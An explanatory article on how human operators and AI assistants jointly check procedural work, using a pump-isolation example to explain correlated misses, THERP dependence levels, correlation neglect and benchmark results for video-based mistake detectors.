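# How human operators and AI assistants detect errors together, and why both can miss the same one

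## What a joint check is and how it fails

In a joint check, two parties look for errors in the same piece of work so that one can catch what the other misses. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have long paired two people for this. An AI system, the assistant, can now replace one of them. Running on a tablet or camera glasses, it follows a procedure alongside the person carrying it out, the operator, and warns when a step looks wrong. A second checker adds protection only when it catches errors that the first misses. An assistant that catches ninety-nine errors in a hundred adds nothing if the operator would have caught the same ninety-nine and both miss the hundredth. An error that neither detects is a joint miss, and its frequency depends on how often the assistant fails on the errors that the operator has missed.

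The US Department of Energy (DOE) recommends second checks at its facilities. Its standard on independent verification explains that any operator can make a mistake, however proficient, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently (DOE, 1993). This reasoning depends on the checks being independent. In *Check Mate*, a framework for human checking in high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides (2018) say the second check should happen at another time and place and draw on different sources of information, so that the first person's beliefs about the work do not influence it. They add that two people sometimes do worse than one, because each relies on the other.

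### Isolating a pump

Suppose a technician has to open pump A, one of two identical pumps side by side, to replace a seal. Before she loosens any bolts, she must cut the pump off from the line that feeds it. Her procedure has three steps: close the valve, lock it, and confirm that the pressure in the pump is zero. An AI assistant has a copy of the procedure, monitors her work through her helmet camera and the plant's sensors, and checks each step before she starts the next.

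This is a simplified version of what American workplace rules require. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sets the order: shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources, put locks or warning tags on the isolating devices, relieve any stored energy, and verify the isolation before starting work. The order matters because locking a valve that is still open keeps it open. A real pump would also need its motor's breaker locked off and probably a second valve closed on the outlet side.

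As the last step before anyone opens an isolated section, someone from the site should show a visiting technician that there is no leakage or pressure inside it. This advice comes from the British guidance document HSG253, as cited in HSM's *HSE webinar follow-up*, a question-and-answer page in a trade magazine.

"Has she closed the valve?" combines three questions. Did she do the step? Did she do it correctly, so that the valve is fully shut and holds? Was it the right step at this point in this job, on the valve for pump A and not its neighbour? Watson and Sides draw nearly the same distinction when they ask whether a checker is confirming that a task is complete, correct, or complete at the right time. A skipped step is a required step that the operator did not carry out, and it fails only the first of these checks.

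The third question is the easiest to forget. A DOE handbook on human error (2009) lists "applying the correct procedure to the wrong situation" among the typical errors of rule-following work. It also describes an operator who means to turn a dilution-valve switch but turns a charging-pump switch, which has an identical grip and sits within an inch of it. A checker who asked only whether he had turned a switch would find no error. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of assistants that watch through a wearer's camera, points out that an action can also be an error because it comes out of order, even if it looks plausible in isolation.

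A correct answer can become outdated. A pressure reading of zero at nine o'clock is weak evidence that the pressure is still zero at ten. Where pressure might build up again, OSHA requires the worker to keep verifying until the job is over or the pressure can no longer build up.

### What the assistant can check against

The assistant can learn about a step from the operator's report, a sensor, or a view of the work. It then compares what it learns with a written reference. Each of the three sources, and the reference itself, leaves something unchecked.

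Self-report, in which the technician says "valve closed" or taps a box on a screen, takes the least effort. The question will remind her of a step she forgot, but her answer establishes only that she believes the valve is closed, or is willing to say so. According to the DOE handbook, a person's mental picture of a system may reflect its true state, its perceived state or the state that training and experience lead the person to expect. Someone who has closed the same valve two hundred times may be reporting what they expect. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a NASA-sponsored study of how airline crews use checklists, describes two ways of completing a checklist item: the pilot sets the control, or verifies that the setting is already correct. The technician may say "closed" after doing either, or neither. If she is wrong, an assistant with no other evidence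 will repeat her error.

Some electronic cockpit checklists include sensed items, which are useful because a sensor reading comes from the equipment and doesn't depend on the operator's memory. But a sensor usually measures something narrower than the step it is checking. A safety consultant once asked OSHA whether an indicator light wired to a disconnect switch could verify that a machine was isolated. OSHA (2012) said it could not, and that the light could serve at most as a redundant sign that the switch was in the "off" position. To verify isolation, the worker has to do something deliberate, such as trying to start the machine. The rules are stricter for exposed electrical parts. A qualified person must test the parts directly, because current can feed back from the other side of an open switch, and because a test done elsewhere doesn't protect someone who has cut off, or is working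 on, the wrong circuit.

The same gap exists at the pump. A position switch on the valve shows that the stem has moved to "closed", but not whether grit on the seat is letting liquid through. A pressure gauge gives more direct evidence of a leak, unless the gauge is blocked or belongs to pump B.

With a camera, the assistant can look for a different set of errors, which Li and colleagues list as missing, incorrect, extra and out-of-order steps. The camera can show which valve the operator touched if the tag is in frame and legible. It can record the action or the result, but footage of hands turning a wheel does not show that the wheel reached its stop, and a picture of a shut valve with a lock on it does not show whether the lock has caught. Neither image shows the inside of the pipe. People's visual checks have the same limit. According to OSHA, looking at a switch handle checks the steps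 taken, but in most cases only a test instrument or an attempted start shows whether those steps worked.

The written reference, which may be the procedure, a piping drawing, a list of valve tags or the work order, describes how things should be. The assistant needs it to judge whether a step was the right one, but it doesn't show what the technician has actually done. The assistant also can't use the reference to check whether the reference itself is correct. If the plant rerouted a pipe last year and nobody corrected the drawing, the assistant will judge every technician's work against the wrong valve. A drawing can also be accurate but belong to a different job.

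An assistant that has all four can compare them. For example, the sheet lists a valve number, the camera picks up the same number on the tag, the position switch shows "closed" and the gauge reads zero. Together they are much better evidence than any one alone, as long as they are separate. If the assistant gets the gauge reading only because the technician reads it aloud, the reading is still a self-report by the technician.

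### Checking in both directions

In one direction, the assistant checks the person. It has to speak without being asked because, as Li and colleagues note, a user in an urgent situation may not know that anything is wrong and so will not ask for help. It also has to speak in time. Watson and Sides distinguish checks that prevent an error from checks that reveal one. A check that reveals an error helps only if the error can still be corrected. For example, warning the technician as she reaches for pump B's valve prevents the error. If the lock is already missing, a warning reveals that error and is useful only until she loosens the first bolt.

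The person also checks the assistant. It gives her instructions, confirmations and alarms, but it is silent for most of the job, and she may well take silence for confirmation. She can check all of these against the tag, the gauge, the feel of the wheel and her knowledge of the plant. Degani and Wiener list this kind of mutual supervision among the purposes of a cockpit checklist. Their main complaint about the paper version is that it has no pointer to separate finished items from unfinished ones. An assistant supplies that pointer, which is convenient, but the operator then stops keeping track of her own place and also has to notice when the pointer is wrong.

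An assistant on a technician's helmet resembles what Watson and Sides call concurrent verification or peer-checking, where two people work at the same time and in the same place. Because it is present during the work, it can stop an error before it happens, which a colleague who checks an hour later cannot do. But it is also exposed to the same bad light, the same misleading gauge, and whatever the technician says, so by the standards of human checking it is not an independent verifier. DOE's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) calls for "truly" independent verification of equipment alignment and absence of energy, and a shared camera view would have trouble meeting that requirement.

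Psychologists studied the human side of joint checks long before AI assistants existed, in people who worked with automated aids such as autopilots and alarms. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of that work, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gives the field its main terms. Complacency is monitoring an automated aid less than its reliability warrants. To show that someone is complacent, one therefore has to establish how often they should check. A technician who double-checks the assistant on every tenth job, because it is nearly always right, may be using her attention sensibly.

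Automation bias is using an aid's output in place of one's own search for information. It produces two kinds of error:

- In a commission error, the operator follows the aid's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. The assistant reports zero pressure, the gauge in front of the technician reads four bar, and she opens the pump.
- In an omission error, the operator fails to notice a problem because the aid did not point it out. The gauge reads four bar, the assistant gives no warning, and she never looks.

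Without the gauge, the wrong report would still mislead her, but her mistake would not be a "commission error" because she would have no contrary information to disregard.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem. It is easy to confuse with a skipped step, which is also an omission in ordinary speech. If the technician forgets the lock, then sees it lying on the bench and goes back, she has briefly skipped a step but made no omission error. She can make an omission error even after carrying out all three steps, if the valve leaks, pressure returns and she fails to notice because the assistant gives no warning.

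### Four routes to a joint miss

Both checkers may use the same wrong reference. For example, an isolation sheet might list pump B's valve under pump A. The technician closes the listed valve, and the assistant, which has the same sheet, confirms that it is the right one.

A joint check can also fail when the reference is correct but both the operator and the assistant rely on the same bad evidence. Suppose a pump's pressure gauge has stuck at zero. The operator reads the gauge directly and the assistant reads it through a camera, so both see zero pressure even though the pump is still full of hot liquid under pressure.

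A third way both can miss the same error is that the case is hard for both, even if they share no document or instrument. The two valves look alike and stand a hand's width apart, and their tags are worn. The technician mistakes one for the other, and so does the assistant's image recognition, although a careful look at either tag would have shown which valve was which.

Finally, a joint check can fail when one party relaxes or defers because of the other. The technician may leave the gauge to the assistant because it has always caught such errors before, or the assistant may accept her "zero pressure" without examining the gauge. People do this with each other too. Watson and Sides attribute weak human checks partly to deference to authority, a reduced sense of responsibility, and false expectations created by information the first person passes to the second.

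A wrong sheet, a stuck gauge or a pair of look-alike valves can mislead both checkers even if they never communicate. Relaxing and deferring happen only because there is another checker, so they need different remedies. Hiding the technician's answer from the assistant until it has made its own judgement would guard against deference but wouldn't fix the gauge. A second gauge would help when the first one fails, but both checkers would still be using the wrong sheet. These problems can also combine. A technician who trusts the assistant may not bother to crack open the drain, the only step that would have revealed the stuck gauge.

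## Calculating the chance that both checks miss

In this example, which uses invented miss rates, jobs like the pump isolation contain 10,000 errors, such as open valves, forgotten locks, and the wrong pump's valve closed. Working alone, the technician misses 5% of them (500) and the assistant misses 10% (1,000). These rates don't determine how many errors both miss. That number could range from zero, if the assistant catches everything she misses, to 500, if it catches none of what she misses.

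If the two fail independently, the assistant misses a tenth of the 500 errors the operator missed, the same rate as for all other errors. Fifty errors, or 0.5% of the total, then get past both. Testing the operator and the assistant separately and multiplying their miss rates gives this same figure, which is usually too low.

### The joint-miss formula

Give each error two scores. H is 1 if the operator misses the error and 0 if she detects it, and A is the same for the assistant. The average of H is her miss rate, pH, and the average of A is the assistant's, pA. The product H·A equals 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability of a joint miss. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

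Cov(H, A) = P(both miss) − pH·pA

The error correlation, phi, measures how far two checkers fail on the same items, with 0 for no association. It is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two scores. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which gives

P(both miss) = pH·pA + phi·√(pH(1 − pH)·pA(1 − pA))

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same equation as a step in a proof about human-AI teams. The paper presents it within a model of how people and machines form confidence, but the equation holds for any two checkers, as long as each either catches or misses an error.

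For the pump, the square root is 0.0654. With a phi of 0.41, the joint miss rate is 0.005 + 0.41 × 0.0654, or about 3.2%, more than six times the 0.5% expected from independent checks. The 0.41 is only illustrative, because it comes from a measurement on other kinds of task, not from people following procedures.

| Out of 10,000 errors | Independent checks | phi = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 50 | 318 |
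| Only the operator misses | 450 | 182 |
| Only the assistant misses | 950 | 682 |
| Both detect | 8,550 | 8,818 |

The conditional miss rate is the probability that the assistant misses an error, given that the operator has missed it. In the right-hand column it is 318 out of 500, or 64%. The assistant therefore catches only 36% of the errors the technician misses, although it catches 90% of errors overall.

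With these miss rates, phi can't exceed about 0.69, because the assistant misses twice as many errors as the operator and their misses can't coincide exactly. A phi of 0.41 is therefore a stronger correlation than it may seem. At 0.69, the assistant's check would catch none of the 500 errors that the operator misses.

Assuming independence produces a larger relative error as the checkers get better. If both miss rates fall to a tenth of their earlier values, to 0.5% and 1%, multiplying them gives a joint miss rate of 0.005%. If phi stays at 0.41, the true rate is about 0.29%, nearly sixty times higher. Phi might change, but a very small joint miss rate calculated by multiplying two small numbers is still suspect.

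The formula can also be used to compare two ways of improving the assistant. Halving its miss rate from 10% to 5%, with phi unchanged, lowers the joint miss rate from 3.2% to 2.2%. Halving phi instead, with the assistant's miss rate unchanged, lowers the joint miss rate to 1.8%. In this example, halving the correlation between the operator's and the assistant's misses helps slightly more than halving the number of errors the assistant misses.

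These calculations assume that an error is stopped if either party detects it, but the technician also has to act on the assistant's warning. If she dismisses one in five of the warnings about errors she missed herself, another 36 of the 10,000 errors get through, raising the total to 3.5%. The percentages refer to errors, not jobs. If one job in 200 contains an error, an undetected error remains in one job in 4,000 when she works alone, one in 40,000 with an independent assistant, and about one in 6,300 with an assistant when phi is 0.41.

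### Cases that are hard for both

Phi measures the overlap but doesn't explain it. One explanation comes from software reliability, where engineers had hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and comparing the outputs. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model of why versions can fail on the same inputs even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and every version is more likely to fail on those.

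The same model fits two checkers. Let θH(x) be the probability that the operator misses an error in case x, and θA(x) the probability that the assistant does. Suppose that within any one case the two fail independently, so both miss with probability θH(x)·θA(x). Averaged over all cases, this gives

P(both miss) = pH·pA + Cov(θH, θA)

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the operator tend to be hard for the assistant too. Suppose one case in ten involves worn valve tags. The operator misses 2% of errors in ordinary cases and 32% in worn-tag cases, for an average of 5%. The assistant misses 4% and 64%, for an average of 10%. Both miss the same error 0.08% of the time in ordinary cases and 20.5% of the time in worn-tag cases. The overall rate of joint misses is 2.1%, about four times the 0.5% that independence predicts, even though neither party has influenced the other.

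Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the versions came from the same pool of possible programs, so each input was equally difficult for all of them. The covariance then becomes the variance of θ, which can't be negative. On average, two such versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and more often if some inputs are harder than others.

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, each with its own hard cases. The covariance can then be zero or negative. Suppose worn tags are hard only for the operator, and glare on the camera lens, which is equally common, is hard only for the assistant. With the same miss rates as before in hard and ordinary cases, the averages remain 5% and 10%, but the joint miss rate drops to 0.32%, below the 0.5% expected if the misses were independent. Strigini and colleagues later applied this reasoning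 to a person and a machine in computer-aided reading of mammograms.

An average miss rate from one plant therefore can't be applied to another, however carefully it was measured. If the second plant has twice the share of worn tags, the joint miss rate in the first example doubles to 4.2%, even with the same technician and assistant. A useful test would report the miss rates separately for each kind of case.

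A wrong isolation sheet or a stuck gauge fits the model as an extreme case in which both parties are almost certain to miss the error. The model doesn't account for one party deferring to the other, because it assumes that neither party's chance of missing an error depends on what the other does.

### The dependence levels in THERP

Nuclear safety analysts needed to estimate the probability of linked human failures long before there was much data on them. Their best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), appeared in draft in Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. In one of the handbook's examples, an operator has to open two valves and has a one in a hundred chance of failing to open each. The chance of missing both is one in ten thousand if the failures are independent, but still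 one in a hundred if an operator who forgets the first valve will certainly forget the second.

THERP puts such links on a scale of five levels, from zero to complete dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, give the equations from the final 1983 edition. Each equation increases k, the probability that the later task fails when nothing links it to the earlier one, to allow for the earlier failure. In the pump example, the operator's miss is the earlier failure and the assistant's check is the later task, so k is 0.10.

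| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | With k = 0.10 | Joint miss rate, operator at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.73% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 1.1% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 2.75% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 5% |

Yang and Park point out that all five equations are weighted averages of k and 1 that differ only in their weights. The weight on 1 is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The illustrative phi of 0.41 corresponds to a weight of about 60%, a little above the 50% for high dependence.

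An analyst picks the level by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. An assistant on the technician's helmet works on the same step in the same place at the same moment, so by those criteria it belongs towards the upper end. This applies THERP loosely, because its levels were designed for human actions, not for a camera and an image-recognition model.

The weights rest on expert judgement. Yang and Park report that the weights had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Swain and Guttmann based their models partly on their own experience, incident reports, interviews and laboratory studies, and wrote that they "make no apology" for relying on judgement where data were missing. They preferred conditional probabilities from actual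 data whenever an analyst could get them. The formulas are therefore useful for seeing how much a conclusion depends on the assumed level of dependence. For example, the pump's joint miss rate nearly quadruples between low and high dependence.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from experiments. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and counted how often one action failed when an earlier one had failed. Among the eight pairs of actions they list, the estimated weight runs from about 20% to 100%. These figures are only weak evidence of strong dependence, because each rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and every listed pair had at least one. They also had to take the value of k, 0.001, from another method. Their regression plausibly suggests that dependence is weaker when the two actions take place in different areas of the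 display, but the analysis is preliminary. They also studied successive actions by the same student, not how often a checker misses an error that somebody else has missed.

None of THERP's five levels allows for an error that makes the next failure less likely. Herberger and Boring (2016) call this negative dependence in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. It occurs in the difficulty model when each checker is strong where the other is weak. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model in which analysts assess how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action and which kinds of mental failure it makes more likely. For an assistant, this seems a better starting point than a general impression of how closely the two checks are linked, because the estimate should be different when both checkers rely on the same gauge than when the operator defers to the assistant.

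Swain and Guttmann also show how a later check can help after both people miss an error. In their example, a technician tests a back-up diesel generator every Monday and forgets to put it back in service after 1% of tests. An inspector who looks immediately afterwards misses 10% of these errors. The generator is therefore out of service, on average, 0.1% of the time. Adding a check four days later that misses 5% of the remaining errors reduces this to about 0.06%. The later check can't prevent the first four days out of service, so it helps a standby generator more than it would help a technician about to open a pump.

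### When the operator relies on the assistant

So far the technician has detected errors just as well with the assistant as without it. If she looks less carefully because it is there, her own miss rate rises, and some of the benefit disappears. Write pH for her miss rate alone, pH′ for her miss rate when the assistant is present, and c for the conditional miss rate. The assistant reduces the number of undetected errors only if

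pH′ × c < pH

Under THERP's high dependence, c is 0.55. If her miss rate stays at 5%, the assistant cuts undetected errors from 5% to 2.75%. If her miss rate rises above 0.05 divided by 0.55, or about 9%, the two together let through more errors than she did alone.

With independent checks, c would be 0.10, and she could miss half of all errors before the benefit of the second check disappeared. Checking slightly less carefully is harmless if the assistant tends to miss different errors than she does, but dangerous if it tends to miss the same ones. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by measuring only how much people relax.

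The calculation holds c fixed, but c will probably change. If she stops looking only for errors that the assistant always catches, her miss rate rises and c falls, but no additional errors get through. If her additional misses are instead all omission errors, every one is a joint miss because the assistant gave no warning either, and she reaches the break-even point at 7.25% rather than 9%. The number of errors that get through therefore depends on which errors she stops looking for, and that can't be determined from her overall miss rate.

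An assistant that asks the operator to read a gauge aloud may make her look at a gauge she would have skipped, and pH′ would then be lower than pH. The inequality covers this case too, but it includes only missed errors. It leaves out correct actions that the assistant talks her out of and the time lost to false alarms.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Operators also have to combine what the assistant reports with what they see themselves. If an operator and the assistant both read zero from the same stuck gauge, the operator may feel twice as sure, even though both readings come from one instrument. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as if it came from independent sources. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists is part of the evidence that people make this mistake with AI advice.

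A group of researchers at MIT and Northwestern University published two models of this problem in 2026. One of them, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), treats knowledge as a collection of separate clues. The person holds some of them and the AI holds some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when everything the AI contributes is new to her, to 1, when she already has all of the AI's clues.

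In their model the person estimates a quantity, such as a pressure, and the loss is her squared error. Precision, written τ, measures how much a source reveals about the quantity. If T is the total precision of her prior knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's advice, a person who ignores the overlap has an expected loss of

1/T + 2λτA/T²

The left-hand term is the loss she would have if the sources were independent. The other term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. Amin and colleagues show that if less than half of the AI's clues are familiar to her, even a weak AI helps. If more than half are familiar, a weak AI makes her estimates worse, and an AI helps only above a certain precision.

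Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, apply the idea to yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to checking a step. Each source's evidence is a number, positive for yes and negative for no, and larger when the evidence is stronger. Someone who neglects the overlap and trusts the AI fully adds the two numbers and goes by the sign. Here τH and τA measure the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and she decides correctly with probability

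Φ((τH + τA) / √(2(τH + τA + 2λτA)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the signal. The denominator is the noise, and the term 2λτA is the part that comes from overlap.

Under this formula, a more accurate AI can lower a person's accuracy more than a less accurate one. If a person working alone is right 76% of the time and already has nine tenths of the AI's clues, an AI that is right 59% of the time on its own lowers her accuracy to 75.4%. An AI that is right 65% of the time lowers it to 75.1%. The better AI provides more evidence, so it influences her decision more, but most of that evidence repeats her own. Any noise in the shared clues counts twice, and there are too few new clues to make up for it.

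As the AI improves further, the new clues begin to outweigh the double counting, and when the AI reaches about 74% accuracy, the pair is back to the 76% that she achieves alone. From there until the AI reaches about 77%, the pair does better than either one alone, which is called complementarity. Above that, the AI does better without her. A more capable AI therefore makes the team worse only when the AI is still weak and the overlap is high, and in this example the loss is under one percentage point.

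A person who knows about the overlap and weighs the evidence correctly never does worse with the AI than without it. Kong and colleagues also find that distrusting the AI can protect someone who doesn't account for the overlap. Giving the AI's evidence half weight reduces the double counting, so a weak AI begins to do harm at an overlap of three quarters instead of one half. However, the person also makes less use of a good AI, so the AI alone outperforms the pair sooner.

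Making the AI bigger may not reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if the AI draws additional clues at random from the same pool, the share that the person already knows stays about the same. The overlap changes when the AI gains access to a different pool, for instance through a new sensor. On this account, a better model reading the same gauge through the same camera would help the technician less than an ordinary model connected to a second gauge.

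Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. They gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Those who saw GPT-4o's responses scored 85%, while GPT-4o alone would have scored 88%.

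The data rule out complete neglect of overlap, but they don't establish how aware of it the workers were. They also couldn't show much harm from double counting, because the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The region where a weak AI does damage remains a prediction. A technician and an assistant with nearly the same view of a valve would probably have far more overlap than a crowd worker and a chatbot, but this experiment didn't test people checking a procedure.

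### A threshold for error correlation

Guo and colleagues ask when a human and an AI together can be more accurate than the better of the two. In their model, each party answers a yes-or-no question and gives its confidence in the answer. A rule then combines the two answers into one. When the two agree, there is nothing to choose between, so any improvement has to come from disagreements, where exactly one of them is right.

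Suppose the technician and the assistant judge whether steps are correct, and the steps include both sound and faulty ones. She is wrong 5% of the time and the assistant 10%. With a phi of 0.41, they disagree on 8.6% of steps, and she is right in 79% of those disagreements. Always siding with her gives 95% accuracy, the same as she achieves alone. To do better, a rule has to use their confidence to pick the right answer in more than 79% of the disagreements.

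According to the theorem, a rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better party only if the error correlation is below a threshold, ρ*. The reasoning is that when errors are strongly correlated, the remaining disagreements tend to be cases where both parties are unsure, so confidence no longer shows whom to believe. If both parties have the same accuracy, a, and it is close to one half, the threshold is approximately a. For example, two parties who are each right 55% of the time would need an error correlation below roughly 0.55.

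The result assumes that both parties' evidence follows bell curves of equal spread, that the two error types are symmetrical, and that the rule uses only answers and confidences. The simple threshold also requires accuracy near chance, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, though they illustrate it with parties who are right 75% and 80% of the time. At 80%, their general formula gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. For the pump example's accuracies of 95% and 90%, it gives about 8. "Keep phi below the accuracy" is therefore unusable for checkers who are nearly always right.

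Their bounds on the size of the gain have a similar problem. The researchers predict that the gain grows with the difference in how well each party's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If that difference is 1 on their scale, the lower bound is a gain of about 20 percentage points, but a technician who is wrong 5% of the time can gain at most five. Guo and colleagues report that their predictions closely match team accuracy on two image-labelling datasets, with correlations above 0.9. This supports the general pattern on such tasks, but the formulas still don't work for very accurate checkers.

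A joint check can also follow a rule that the theorem doesn't cover, such as stopping the job whenever either party objects. Under that rule, adding the assistant can't increase missed errors, whatever the value of phi, as long as the technician checks as carefully as before. The drawback is more false alarms, because the job also stops whenever either party wrongly objects to a sound step. The theorem also leaves out conversation. A technician who disagrees with the assistant can wipe the dirt off the tag and ask it to look again, and they may reach an answer that neither had given before.

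## Benchmark tests of assistants that watch a person work

The pump example used an invented miss rate of 10% for the assistant. Benchmark tests measure actual miss rates on recorded video. Researchers film people cooking, assembling furniture or repairing machines, usually with a head-mounted camera, and annotators mark each step as correct or mistaken. An assistant then processes the recordings. Its recall is the share of marked mistakes it flags, so its miss rate is one minus its recall. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are for real mistakes. Many papers combine recall and precision into a single number, F1, which is high only if both are high.

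Most assistants in these tests miss far more than 10% of mistakes, and those that miss few usually raise many false alarms.

### From video to alarm

In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that judges each step while the person is still working, using only past frames. They tested it on cooking, assembly and similar tasks, but the pump isolation can illustrate how it works.

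PROVIA first has to divide the video into steps, because the video doesn't come with labels showing where one action ends and the next begins. For every frame, a neural network estimates the chance that a step has just ended. When the accumulated chance since the last step ended reaches one half, PROVIA ends the current step and starts the next.

The assistant then has to recognise the step. PROVIA describes each step by a verb, an object and a tool, and assigns probabilities to the possible labels instead of settling on one. For a hand on a valve wheel, it might assign 70% to "close" and 30% to "open".

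Next, PROVIA compares the step with the allowed orders, which it learns from recordings of people who did the job correctly. If some technicians hang a warning tag before fitting the lock and others hang it after, the map of the procedure has two branches. Where different sequences of past steps lead to the same next steps, PROVIA can merge them into one state. An order that no demonstrator used remains possible but unlikely, with a probability of 10% when there are four demonstrations.

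In this design, the assistant compares a person's work with what people have done before, not with the written procedure. If everyone in the recordings skips the pressure check and the annotators don't object, the assistant will learn that skipping it is normal. The assistant and the operators would then share a blind spot, a class of errors that both tend to miss for the same reason.

A mistake also changes how the assistant should interpret the steps that follow. Suppose the technician closes the valve on pump B by mistake. If the assistant keeps only one record of progress and ticks off "valve closed", it will treat the lock as the right next step. If it ignores the action instead, it can't explain why she goes back to reopen valve B.

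PROVIA therefore keeps a running summary of what the operator did, including mistakes, and a separate record of accepted progress, which advances only when a step is correct. If the operator closes valve B instead of valve A, the summary includes that action, but the accepted progress stays at the point where valve A is still open. Fitting the lock next would then be out of order, and reopening valve B can be recognised as a correction.

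Finally, the assistant has to decide whether to raise an alarm. PROVIA compares the odds of a mistake after watching a step with the odds before. If the chance of a mistake rises from 10% to 25%, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:3, which gives the step a score of 3. PROVIA then updates a running total:

new total = (1 + old total) × score

When the total reaches a threshold, PROVIA raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. Starting from zero, one step with a score of 3 gives a total of 3, and a second such step in a row raises it to 12. With a threshold of 10, the alarm would come only after the second step.

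The threshold depends on a false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms per minute of correct work that the designers will accept. Wen and colleagues used a separate set of recordings to find the threshold with the highest recall within each budget, then applied it unchanged to the test recordings. Tuning the threshold on the test recordings would make any detector look better than it is.

### Misses and false alarms in an hour's work

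The two largest tests of PROVIA used CaptainCook4D, a set of cooking videos, and HoloAssist, which covers a mixture of manual tasks. When limited to 0.1 false alarms a minute, PROVIA found 15.4% of the mistakes on CaptainCook4D and 3.4% on HoloAssist. The best of the three competing detectors found 12.8% and 1.5%.

A looser budget raises recall. The table applies the published rates to an imaginary job with an hour of correct work and ten mistakes. It also shows the best result from three controls that don't use the video. They raise alarms based on elapsed time, the number of steps so far, or how often people made mistakes at that point in the training recordings.

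| Budget per minute | False alarms allowed | Found in cooking | Found without video | Found in mixed tasks | Found without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

In the cooking columns, allowing sixty false alarms instead of six cuts the missed mistakes from 8.5 to 1.6. But a control that only counts steps does almost as well at the loosest false-alarm budget, so the camera adds very little there. The camera's benefit is clearer at the strict budget and on the mixed tasks, where recall is low.

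Ten mistakes an hour is also a lot for a trained technician. CaptainCook4D has many because it includes deliberate errors, and nearly a third of its test steps are wrong. If a technician made one mistake in the hour and the cooking rates still applied, an assistant would have a 15% chance of catching it and could raise six false alarms within the strict budget. At that limit, only about one alarm in forty would be real. PROVIA stayed under the strict budget on CaptainCook4D, with 0.075 false alarms a minute. At that rate, about one alarm in thirty would be real.

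The scoring is also slightly lenient. An alarm counts if it comes at the mistaken step or at the next decision, and one alarm can count for two consecutive mistakes. When Wen and colleagues counted each alarm only for its own step, recall at the strict budget fell from .154 to .094 on CaptainCook4D and from .034 to .023 on HoloAssist.

On IndustReal, a small assembly dataset, no detector beat all three controls at any false-alarm limit. At 0.1 false alarms a minute, PROVIA found about 10% of the mistakes and the elapsed-time control found 29%. But the test set has only 17 mistakes, and the thresholds were set using only four, so this result is weak evidence about which method is better.

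The record of what the person did seems to matter. When Wen and colleagues cleared it before every step, recall on CaptainCook4D at the strict budget fell from .154 to .112. The map of allowed step orders contributed much less. Removing the estimate of where the person was on the map slightly improved the ranking of mistakes on CaptainCook4D, where each recipe had on average only about four error-free demonstrations. The maps had barely more than one next step from each point, so they contained little information about alternative orders.

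The timing of the alarms is more encouraging. At 0.5 false alarms a minute, 82% of PROVIA's detections on CaptainCook4D came before the next step, with a median delay of 9.3 seconds after the mistake ended. That might be soon enough to correct a wrongly closed valve, but not a bolt loosened too early.

### A perfect score without any video

Wen and colleagues included the controls because an earlier test had a serious flaw. Two previous detectors, PREGO and DTGL (both 2024), used recordings of people assembling toys and putting up tents. Researchers cut each test video at its first mistake. The detector divided the remaining video into segments, and the scoring rule labelled the last one as the mistake.

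The detector therefore determined how many segments there were, and the last one was always the mistake. A fixed-time rule can exploit this by marking two events in every video and labelling the first correct and the second a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that this rule scores a perfect F1 of 1.000 on both sets without using any video frames.

DTGL's published scores were .54 and .47, and PREGO's were .33 and .29. Wen and colleagues also built a less blatant control that used only the typical length and number of steps in correct recordings. It scored .50 on the toys and .52 on the tents, about the same as DTGL and well above PREGO. Since a method with no visual information can do as well as these detectors or better, we can't tell from their scores whether they recognised mistakes. This doesn't prove that either detector ignored the video.

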